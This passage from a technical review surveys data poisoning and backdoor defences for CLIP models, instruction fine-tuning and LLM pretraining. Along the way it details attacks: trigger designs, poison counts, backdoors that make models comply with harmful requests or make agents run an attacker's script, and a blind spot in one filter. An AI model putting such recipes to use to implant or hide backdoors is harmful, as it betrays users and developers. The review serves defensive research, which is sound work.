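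SafeCLIP's split was much less accurate in these tests. A poisoned pair looked more suspicious than a clean one 83% of the time for the patch, but only 57% for Blended and 46% for Nashville, which is no better than guessing. The two groups used different learning rates and batch sizes, and nobody has tested whether that explains the difference. The near-zero rates in the original papers are best read as results for particular settings.

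*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher attack success rates than the original papers, using more poison. With 0.5% of a million pairs poisoned, 56.25% of targeted attacks succeeded against RoCLIP and 6.25% against SafeCLIP. On MS COCO, a set of about 80,000 images, the Blended attack succeeded against SafeCLIP 36.67% of the time when 5% of the data was poisoned.

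Their own defence, OTCCLIP, keeps RoCLIP's pool but compares images and captions in more detail. RoCLIP reduces each to a single vector, so a small mismatch can disappear in the overall impression. OTCCLIP instead compares patches of the image with individual words. If $C_{uv}$ is the mismatch between patch $u$ and word $v$, it looks for the cheapest way to pair them all up:

$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}$$

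The weight $T_{uv}$ is how much of patch $u$ is matched to word $v$, and every patch and word must be fully matched. A small extra term makes the problem faster to solve. The model then trains on each image paired with the caption in the pool with the lowest total.

OTCCLIP stopped every attack on the million image-text pairs except Blended, which succeeded 0.3% of the time. Its average zero-shot accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 10.4% for ordinary CLIP. But it has to solve the pairing problem between each image and every caption in a pool of 10,000, and the paper describes this computation as an obstacle on large datasets.

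### Removing outliers after a first training run

Huang, Erfani and colleagues let an ordinary CLIP model learn the backdoor, then examine its image embeddings. The embeddings of images with the trigger patch are close together and far from those of all other images. At a 0.01% poisoning rate, a patched image in a random batch of 2,048 will usually be the only one, so all its neighbours in the batch are distant.

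Their method measures this with a score from the study of outliers. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with $k=16$. The score compares that distance with the same distance for each of the 16 neighbours:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }q}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

An image in a sparse region next to denser regions scores above 1. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time in each of the ten attacks tested. The defence in the table uses a refined version of the score, removes the highest-scoring 10% of the data and trains a new model from scratch.

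Removing 230,000 pairs to catch a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most one percentage point. Many of the removed pairs were useless anyway, such as those with placeholders for images that were no longer available. When the new model also trained with a SafeCLIP-style loss on images alone, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, and accuracy was slightly higher than without a defence.

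Scoring takes about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the extra training run takes about 100 processor-hours for this dataset. The scores were less reliable with a vision transformer, another common type of image encoder, so Huang, Erfani and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any type of encoder on the cleaned data.

The method found a backdoor that nobody had planted. The original Conceptual Captions contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. The researchers reconstructed a trigger from their model and pasted it onto ImageNet photographs, and the model then classified 92.38% of them as the cake. The same procedure gave 98.92% on a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on a related set of 12 million pairs. For an ordinary class, great white sharks, it gave at most 45.37%.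 Defenders can look for accidental backdoors like this one by counting repeated captions.

### When the caption fits the image

Similarity-based defences look for pictures that contradict their captions, but in a clean-label attack the poisoned pictures match their captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested such an attack by adding a trigger patch only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. It succeeded 95% of the time, but needed seven times as much poisoned data as the version with false captions. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, patching correctly labelled images mostly fails.

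SafeCLIP's split did slightly worse than guessing on these pairs, as expected when the captions are correct. RoCLIP stopped the attack, probably because cropping and borrowed captions both weaken the link between the patch and the word "banana". Outlier removal also stopped it, but it separates poisoned images from clean ones less reliably on larger datasets. A poisoned image received a higher outlier score than a clean one 97% of the time on Conceptual Captions and about 90% on the set of 12 million pairs.

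A similar problem arises when attackers choose pairs of classes that look alike. Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on eight such pairs, including cats and dogs, and report that it still worked. The test was mild because they used only 15 poisoned image-text pairs.

The attacker can also put the trigger in the text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToxicTextCLIP* that websites often crop or compress images, which can destroy a trigger patch, but usually leave captions intact. In their attack, a trigger word or sentence in a search query makes the model return pictures of the attacker's chosen class.

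Earlier attackers reused captions that mentioned the target class, but many of these captions describe a background that doesn't fit the class. ToxicTextCLIP removes a few words at a time from each caption to separate the background from the object, keeps captions whose background fits the target class, and generates more like them. These captions read naturally, so a person or a grammar filter would be unlikely to reject them. The best backdoor put a picture of the target class first in 98.68% of triggered searches. The paper reports that neither RoCLIP nor SafeCLIP stops the attack.

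### Filtering with a trusted model

A defender who already has a clean CLIP model can use it to score the new image-caption pairs and drop those with low similarity. The clean model was not trained on the trigger, so it still represents an image of a ship with the trigger patch as a ship, and the pair scores low if the caption describes a cat. This avoids a difficulty with SafeCLIP, which judges pairs using the same model that is learning from them.

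Yang and colleagues describe this method in their SafeCLIP paper as a way to clean fine-tuning data, but note that it requires a clean model and that the right threshold varies between attacks. Clean models are hard to find because most available CLIP models were themselves trained on unchecked web data. The OpenCLIP model with the birthday-cake trigger, for example, would presumably fail to filter out the pairs that implanted its backdoor. Even a clean model is unlikely to filter out a patched image of a banana with a caption about bananas, because the caption matches the image.

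Even so, the filter does well in *TraceGuard* (September 2026), which tests ten defences against five attacks on image-text pretraining. Filtering by CLIPScore, a standard measure of how well a caption fits an image, was the only defence that improved protection against all five, with little loss of usefulness. RoCLIP gave the most protection against ToxicTextCLIP, which conflicts with Yao and colleagues' claim. TraceGuard's own defence, which combines several features of each pair, did about as well as CLIPScore on three attacks and slightly better on a fourth, but gave no protection against ToxicTextCLIP.

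Other recent work is less favourable to filtering by a separate model. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reviews it along with the other defences and concludes that none is effective enough in practice. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested three filters based on unmodified CLIP encoders at a later stage of training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between answers about images. The filters had trouble telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

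### From three million pairs to 400 million

The original CLIP learned from about 130 times as many image-text pairs as the largest dataset in Yang and colleagues' tests. Their undefended model classified fewer than one in five ImageNet pictures correctly, so it is a poor proxy for a deployed model. Carlini and Terzis's results suggest that attacks get easier with scale, because larger networks were easier to backdoor and the number of poisoned pairs needed grew more slowly than the dataset.

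SafeCLIP's results at different sizes point both ways:

| Pairs in the dataset | Share in the first safe set | Poison in the safe set | Poisoned pairs, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.25% | 0.00176% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 11.38% | 0.000375% | 0.4 |
| 3 million | 17.79% | 0.000606% | 3 |

The safe set grows, so less of the data goes unused early on. But the share of poison in it stopped falling after a million pairs. If the rates in the last row held for 400 million pairs, the first safe set would contain about 430 poisoned pairs, and 300 were enough to backdoor models trained on up to 3 million pairs. An attacker would have to plant 200,000 pairs in total to get 430 into the safe set, and later splits might remove some of those. The method might therefore still work at that scale, but these figures are a reason to test it there.

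Outlier removal has been tested on 12 million image-text pairs, where it still ranked most kinds of poison as more anomalous than nearly all clean data. Those tests measured only detection and did not include training a new model on the cleaned data. At 400 million pairs, the extra training run would be the main obstacle.

A defender can run the same planted-trigger trial as for an image classifier on a random sample of one million image-text pairs, at roughly 35 processor-hours per training run. The triggers should include a patch on images with correct captions, which needs more pairs than the other triggers. They should also include a rare phrase in the captions, which the defender tests by searching with the phrase and checking which images are returned. A trigger that fails in the trial might still work on the full run's larger network, so the defender should also plant a few triggers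 in the real data and test the finished model for them. These triggers should be aimed at harmless target classes that the model will never need.

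## Fine-tuning language models on untrusted instruction data

Developers turn a language model that has only learned to predict text into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of instructions paired with good responses. They buy these pairs from contractors, collect them from users or download them from public datasets. A developer may trust the base model but not the pairs. An attacker who writes a few of them can make the model insult users, refuse ordinary requests or comply with dangerous ones whenever a trigger appears.

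The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", a whole sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie", a grammatical pattern, or a writing style such as the Bible's. It can also be the topic of the user's question, as in the virtual prompt injection that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A filter that looks for odd words would miss this trigger, because the question doesn't have to contain any particular word.

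### What changes from classification

Like web captions, instruction responses don't fall into a fixed set of classes, so a defender has no target class to look for. Fine-tuning also lasts only one to five epochs, which leaves little time to separate examples the model learns quickly from those it learns slowly. The base model already writes fluent text, so the loss on clean examples probably starts low, which makes any gap between clean and poisoned examples harder to see.

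Attacks are also harder to score. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each response is rude or refuses without a valid reason. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) searches for typical refusal phrases and counts any response to a harmful request that lacks them as a successful attack, even if the response is nonsense.

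Attack success rates therefore need a baseline from a clean model. Kim and Lee fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on clean data, then tested it on instructions rewritten to fit a grammatical trigger. It refused 33% of them, probably because the rewriting had garbled many of the questions, so these refusals are not evidence of a backdoor.

### How much poison an attacker needs

In 2023, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older text model, treat a chosen phrase as negative, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

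Souly and colleagues then tested whether adding clean data makes poisoning less effective. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions followed by a three-word trigger and a harmful answer. Varying the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. Without the trigger, or with a similar phrase in its place, the Llama model still refused most harmful requests.

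A defender therefore cannot rely on a low poisoning rate in a large dataset. However, Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples and increased only the number of ordinary instructions, so they did not test whether adding thousands of extra refusals would weaken the backdoor.

Poisoned responses can be free of harmful content. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added one word to the end of harmful questions and gave each question only the response "Sure". They mixed between 5 and 250 of these examples, along with an equal number of refusals, into datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 and trained for one epoch. They tested the models on 100 new harmful questions that the base model had refused.

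With about 50 poisoned examples, the Llama models began nearly every response to a triggered question with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases they then gave a harmful answer. For the one-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate levelled off at about 80%, compared with less than 15% without the trigger. The size of the dataset and the choice of trigger word made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure", but ended its response there. A test that only checks for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack.

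In a further test, Tan and colleagues removed all harmful questions from the training data and attached the trigger to ordinary ones. With at least 150 poisoned examples, the one-billion-parameter Llama answered about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger and 5% without it. This attack is weaker, but screening the data for harmful content would find nothing.

Fifty poisoned examples are not always enough to implant a backdoor. Kim and Lee poisoned 10% of Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction pairs, to make Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B rude when a prompt contained a trigger. Even with about 5,200 poisoned examples, the trigger "cf" worked only 12.8% of the time, though a full sentence inserted as the trigger worked 64.2% of the time. They suggest that Qwen3's much longer pretraining makes it harder to change. Their learning rate was also a tenth of the rate Souly et al. and Tan et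 al. used for Llama, which may explain part of the difference.

### Limiting capacity and training time

The simplest defences try to stop the model from learning the trigger by limiting fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues proposed this in *Moderate-Fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022). They found that a language model fine-tuned on poisoned classification data learned the ordinary task first and the trigger later, so they trained for fewer epochs, lowered the learning rate or reduced the number of weights that could change.

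A common way to reduce that number is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ can have 4,096 rows and 4 columns, and $A$ can have 4 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues observed that language models learn the trigger faster than the ordinary task, because the link between trigger and label is a simpler pattern. Their method rescales the low-rank updates so that the model favours the more complicated patterns of the ordinary task. Loss on poisoned images also drops early in training, which suggests that networks learn triggers quickly. Stopping training early helps only if the model learns the trigger after the ordinary task, and a defender cannot know that in advance.

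Both methods come from text classification, and later experiments on generated text suggest that a small correction and a short run are not enough to prevent backdoors. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on poisoned question-answering data for three epochs, using LoRA with the same rank of 4. Without a further defence, the attacks succeeded between 49.8% and 99.5% of the time. Both Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues implanted their backdoors in a single epoch.

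Limiting capacity may still weaken a backdoor. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) found that updating all the weights instead of using LoRA raised accuracy on classification tasks by an average of 6.3 percentage points but also made backdoors stronger. LoRA and a low learning rate are therefore simple precautions for a developer who can accept slightly worse results, but they don't replace the other defences.

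### Letting a weaker model absorb the trigger

Another approach trains a weak model alongside the main one. A trigger word is easy to learn, so the weak model should pick it up and leave the harder task to the main model. In the denoised product of experts (2023), the two models make a joint prediction during training:

$$p(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\; p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)$$

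Suppose a negative film review contains the trigger "cf" and the false label "positive". The weak model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, while the main model gives it 0.5. The joint probability is 0.99, so the loss is close to zero. The gradient on the main model's score for "positive" has size 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the main model had trained alone. This small gradient does little to teach the main model the trigger. The developer discards the weak model after training. The "denoised" part of the method deals with the false labels that remain in the data.

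The honeypot defence (2023) attaches a small classifier to the lower layers of the language model, where simple features such as trigger words are detectable. Examples that this classifier fits easily get less weight in the main model's training.

Both defences were designed for classification, and Kim and Lee note that most defences for language models were too. For text generation, the weak model would have to predict whole responses, and it might learn common phrases and ordinary politeness along with the trigger. A topic trigger might also be too subtle for a weak model to learn, and the main model would then learn it.

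### Adding the defender's own triggers

Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, deliberately adds harmless backdoors to the training data and then removes them, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. It works as follows:

1. Choose four rare strings, such as "mn" and "bb", and give each a fixed response made of random words. Put each string into 1% of the training examples and replace their responses with the matching random words.
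2. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset for three epochs. It learns the defender's triggers along with any that the attacker has planted.
3. Take 128 examples that a person has checked, and make a copy of each with each defensive trigger added. Fine-tune for up to five more epochs, so that the model gives the normal response even when a trigger is present.

Let $x$ be a clean instruction, $y$ its proper response, $x_d$ the instruction with a defensive trigger, and $y_d$ the random words. If $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a response, the loss in step 3 is

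$$\text{CE}(x,y)\;-\;\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second rewards the model for preferring the proper response. Kim and Lee set $\lambda$ to 0.1. As written, the second term has almost no effect when one response is far more probable than the other, which is common with whole sentences. Anyone implementing the method should check the formula against the published code.

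Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca and tested two target behaviours, rudeness and unjustified refusal. The table gives attack success rates for rudeness. The style trigger is the way GPT-4o phrases an instruction when asked to rewrite it.

| Trigger | Llama2-7B, undefended | Llama2-7B, defended | Qwen3-8B, undefended | Qwen3-8B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 83.5% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
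| Grammatical pattern | 96.3% | 0% | 87.6% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Style | 83.5% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |

For unjustified refusals, no attack on the two defended models succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples was much less effective. On Llama2-7B, it stopped the style trigger for rudeness, but the other three triggers still worked at least 80% of the time. MB-Defense also stopped a more natural trigger, the phrase "As my personal assistant," at the start of a prompt.

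Defended models lose considerable ordinary ability. GPT-4o judged 90.4% of responses correct from Qwen3-8B trained on clean data, but only about 80% on average from the eight defended models. For Llama2-7B, the corresponding drop was from 57.8% to about 53%. Kim and Lee report a loss of less than seven points, but they compare the defended models with the poisoned ones, which were worse than a model trained on clean data.

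The method can also strengthen a backdoor. On Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, the rare string made the undefended model rude 7.3% of the time. With six defensive triggers instead of four, this rose to 78.9%. With one defensive trigger, the grammatical attack's success rate rose from 43.6% to 99.1%. Kim and Lee think too many triggers teach the model to treat any odd pattern as a signal for a special response. On Llama2-7B, the defence also failed against some attacks when each trigger appeared in 0.1% of the data, and when the defensive responses were normal sentences instead of random words.

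The reason the method works is uncertain. Kim and Lee found that the changes the attacker's and defender's triggers made to the model's internal activations overlapped far more than random directions do. But for the rare-string attack that causes rudeness, a harmless string that had never been a trigger overlapped with the attacker's trigger slightly more than the defender's triggers did. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect only the presence of an unfamiliar word.

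Iwahana and colleagues found stronger similarity between backdoors with the same purpose. They compared pairs of triggers that make a model answer harmful requests, using the average change in the model's activations when each trigger is added. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1 for two triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. They caution that similar outputs may explain part of the similarity.

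Their defence adds 200 examples in which a known trigger leads to a harmful answer, then fine-tunes the model on 200 triggered requests paired with refusals. They tested it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, and report that it greatly reduced attack success with little loss of usefulness. Their test used far less poison than Kim and Lee's, so it is closer to a realistic attack. However, the defender must know what the attacker wants. The defender also deliberately trains the model to give harmful answers, so, as with anti-backdoor learning, checkpoints from before the last stage are unsafe to release.

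### Filtering by gradient

GradSentry looks for poisoned examples before fine-tuning starts. It needs no clean examples and no knowledge of the attack:

1. Feed each example to the base model and compute the gradient for its output layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for every token. Keep one-eighth of the rows and columns to save time.
2. Compute the 16 largest singular values of this matrix, $s_1$ to $s_{16}$. They measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions.
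3. Divide each value by their sum to get $p_j$, and compute the normalised entropy $H$ below.
4. Plot the scores of all the examples. If they form two humps, place the cut-off in the valley between them. Otherwise use 0.7.
5. Discard the examples above the cut-off and fine-tune on the rest.

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

If one direction accounts for 90% of the total and the other 15 share the rest equally, $H$ is about 0.21. If all 16 are equal, $H$ is 1. Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples score higher because the model learns both the ordinary task and the trigger from them, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

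The experiments tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each attack made the model insert a link to a malicious website in its answers. The last column gives the share of examples that the filter discarded when the dataset contained no poison.

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, filtered | Clean data discarded |
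|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 49.8% to 99.0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 94.0% to 99.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 95.0% to 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 95.9% to 99.1% | 0% | 0.6% |

Accuracy never fell more than 1.7 percentage points below the undefended model's. The filter caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. At 1%, these datasets contain 34 to 50 poisoned examples, which is close to the number Tan and colleagues needed. The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so filtering all 52,000 Alpaca examples would take 17 to 43 minutes.

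The results may depend on the attacker's choice of response. Each token of a response adds at most one direction to the gradient of the output layer, so if the loss covers only the response, a response of $T$ tokens scores at most $\ln T/\ln 16$. "Sure" followed by an end marker is two tokens and scores at most 0.25, far below the cut-off. GradSentry would then miss the compliance-only attack entirely.

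The added link also makes poisoned answers longer than the short factual answers typical of question-answering data, so the score may partly measure length. Many clean responses in ordinary instruction data are several paragraphs long and might score high too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test such data. A defender can check for this by plotting the score against response length.

Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the filter. The attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and put part of the correct answer before the link, and the filter still caught every poisoned example. The link stayed the same, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who chooses a shorter response. They also acknowledge that an attacker could try to minimise the score directly.

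SCOUT removes one word at a time instead of examining gradients. It trains a small temporary classifier on the suspect data and measures how much each word raises the score of the target class:

$$S(w,x) = f(x) - f(x \setminus w)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the target class, and $x \setminus w$ is the text without the word $w$. SCOUT averages this effect over all the examples that contain the word and discards target-class examples that contain any of the most influential words. This increases training time by 19% to 32%.

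Afane and colleagues tested SCOUT mostly on classification. After filtering, rare-word triggers succeeded 3–24% of the time, but style triggers still succeeded 42–67% of the time, probably because no single word carries a style. They also tested small medical chatbots, with up to about a billion parameters, in which questions about eyesight triggered a recommendation for a particular clinic. Filtering reduced the attack's success rate from 31–100% to 0–52%. SCOUT works only when the target is known, and since it always treats the highest-scoring words as suspicious, it would discard some examples from a clean dataset too.

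### A workable order of steps

For open-ended instruction data, GradSentry and MB-Defense have the best published results. GradSentry costs less accuracy, but its tests cover only short answers. MB-Defense has worked on general instructions, but it damages the model more and depends on a good choice of settings. A developer with suspect data could combine them, although neither paper tests the combination:

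1. **Look for repeated structure.** Group identical or nearly identical responses, and count the first and last words of the prompts. Tan and colleagues recommend looking for many different prompts with the same one-word response, especially when the prompts concern dangerous subjects. This check covers the case that GradSentry would probably miss.
2. **Write or verify clean examples.** MB-Defense needs 128. Prepare separate test prompts, both ordinary and harmful, that did not come from the supplier.
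3. **Plant known triggers in a copy of the data**, as in the trial for image classifiers. Use a rare word, an inserted sentence, a style and a topic, with about 50 examples each. Pair some with a harmless behaviour that is easy to score, such as answering in German, and others with a one-word response. Add more examples of any trigger that fails on an undefended model.
4. **Run the gradient filter on the copy.** Check how many planted examples it finds and read a sample of what it discards. If the scores don't form two humps, the fixed cut-off of 0.7 is a guess. The best value was about 0.7 for some models and 0.8 for others.
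5. **Fine-tune with defensive triggers if any planted trigger survives.** Add them only after filtering, because the filter might discard their random-word responses. Start with Kim and Lee's settings, and use different strings for the planted and defensive triggers.
6. **Repeat the successful procedure on the original data.**

Kim and Lee's main fine-tuning stage took between five and eight hours on four A100 GPUs, and the removal stage took less than an hour. An undefended trial, a defended trial and the final run would therefore together take about a day for a dataset the size of Alpaca.

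### Signs of failure on ordinary prompts

Unlike most backdoored image classifiers, a backdoored language model may misbehave without the trigger. When Kim and Lee used a writing style to trigger refusals, Llama2-7B's accuracy on clean prompts fell from 57.8% to 16.5%, probably because many ordinary prompts resembled that style closely enough to activate the backdoor. So a sudden rise in unexplained refusals is a reason to examine the data, even if no one has found a trigger.

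Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect with small amounts of poisoned data. Before the models had learned exactly when to output "Sure", they sometimes did so in response to harmful questions without the trigger. This became rare once there were 50 to 100 poisoned examples, so a developer who sees no such responses cannot conclude that the data is clean.

A developer should also compare how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even on clean data, so Iwahana and colleagues add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. If the fine-tuned model answers more harmful requests when no trigger is present, the cause may therefore be a side effect of training rather than a backdoor, but the model is unsafe to release in either case.

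After MB-Defense, the developer should test each defensive trigger. If one still produces random words, the removal stage has failed, and the attacker's trigger may have survived too. If random words appear in response to ordinary prompts, the defensive backdoors have spread beyond their triggers. Small losses of quality are harder to detect. Kim and Lee used 218 test prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so detecting a loss of two or three points requires a much larger test set.

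## Pretraining language models in a single pass

A developer who fine-tunes a language model usually trusts the base model, but that model was itself pretrained on text from the web. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and uses most documents only once. Nobody has shown that the procedures developed for image classifiers can keep a backdoor out of a model trained this way. Most of them need something a single pass over text doesn't provide, such as repeated measurements of the same example. Cleaning and ordering the data look more promising, but researchers have hardly tested them against backdoors.

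### About 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, following a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

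The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a made-up trigger word. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary openings, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is very high for random text. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any model.

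The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. They make up only 0.00016% of the largest model's data, or one document per billion tokens, but the additional clean text did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They tested it by resuming training from public checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training was about as easy to poison as one from the end.

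They then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor weakened slowly but did not disappear. In one run, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took much more training than the last. Even backdoors that had all started out working almost every time faded at different rates, depending on how the poison had been spread over the batches. During the clean training, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

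Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues do not settle whether more complex ones need more documents. They also report that later training the model as an assistant removed the backdoors they had implanted during pretraining.

### Whether the poison survives later training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on good responses and then on pairs of better and worse responses, the second stage being called direct preference optimisation. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning survives both stages. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards: making the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt, and prefer one product or false fact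 over another. The gibberish attack persisted even with only 0.001% of tokens poisoned. The fourth attack, which used a trigger to make the model answer harmful requests, did not persist.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that larger models retain less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. The poisoned text favoured one company over another and used no trigger. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by 2.6 points after fine-tuning. For a 65-million-parameter model, the figures were 18.6 and 7.4 points.

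In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. Post-training used clean data and included reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

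They compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in an ordinary request. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the malicious command, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
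|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. A 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts could result from an average success rate of only 8% per attempt, although the true average could be much higher. Even 8% is dangerous in an agent that people use thousands of times a day.

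The attacks' success depended heavily on the format of the poison. The results above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a manual page explaining which command to use with a certain path. When the poison was sample conversations instead, the file-path attack on the largest model succeeded 3.2% of the time.

The trends may be opposite because ordinary fine-tuning data corrects a general bias but contains no examples of the trigger. This would also explain why the trigger for harmful answers failed, since safety training covers harmful requests directly. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

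Hu and colleagues' attack needed far more poison than Souly and colleagues' did. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of the short documents Hu and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, their attack on the largest model succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The claim that 250 documents are enough therefore holds for simple behaviours measured directly after pretraining. No published experiment shows that so few documents can make a finished agent run malicious commands.

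The developer is unlikely to notice the poison in ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Their backdoor also hardly worked until fine-tuning taught the model the conversation format, so a developer who tested only the base model would have missed it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison harms a model's general quality. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly follows a power of the poisoning rate $\epsilon$:

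$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

The experiments used much more poisoned data than a backdoor needs and did not measure attack success. The exponent $a$ also changed during training and with model size, so the formula cannot reliably predict the effect of 250 documents.

### Which assumptions fail

Anti-backdoor learning trains for 20 epochs, then isolates the examples with the lowest loss. A single-pass run measures each document's loss only once, before the model has learned from that document. The text in the gibberish attack would also have high loss, so the method would fail to isolate it. If tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, no model can get its average loss on them below $\ln 200{,}000$, or about 12.2, which is far higher than the loss on ordinary text.

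A defender could score the whole corpus with the finished model, remove the suspicious documents and train again. Scoring takes about a third as much compute as training, so the whole procedure would take about 2.3 times the compute of an ordinary run. Nearly all the removed documents would also be clean. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a 260-billion-token corpus holds 260 million of them, and removing the most suspicious 1% would discard 2.6 million, of which at most 250 would be poisoned.

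The decoupling defence learns features without labels, but in text each token is the label for the tokens before it. The defender can remove that label only by not training on the token, and would first have to know which tokens to skip. Adaptive splitting fails as it does on web captions, because the text has no classes to draw seeds from.

Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent of image augmentation, and it destroys some triggers. In the computational propaganda paper, GPT-4o-mini rewrote several hundred poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. A rare trigger word survived in 6.7% of pages and random characters in 1.2%, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. At those rates, an attacker would have to plant about 3,700 documents for 250 to keep their trigger word, or about 21,000 for 250 to keep their random characters. Hu and colleagues' prose would probably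 survive much better, though they did not test this, because a faithful paraphrase of a manual page has to keep its file paths and commands.

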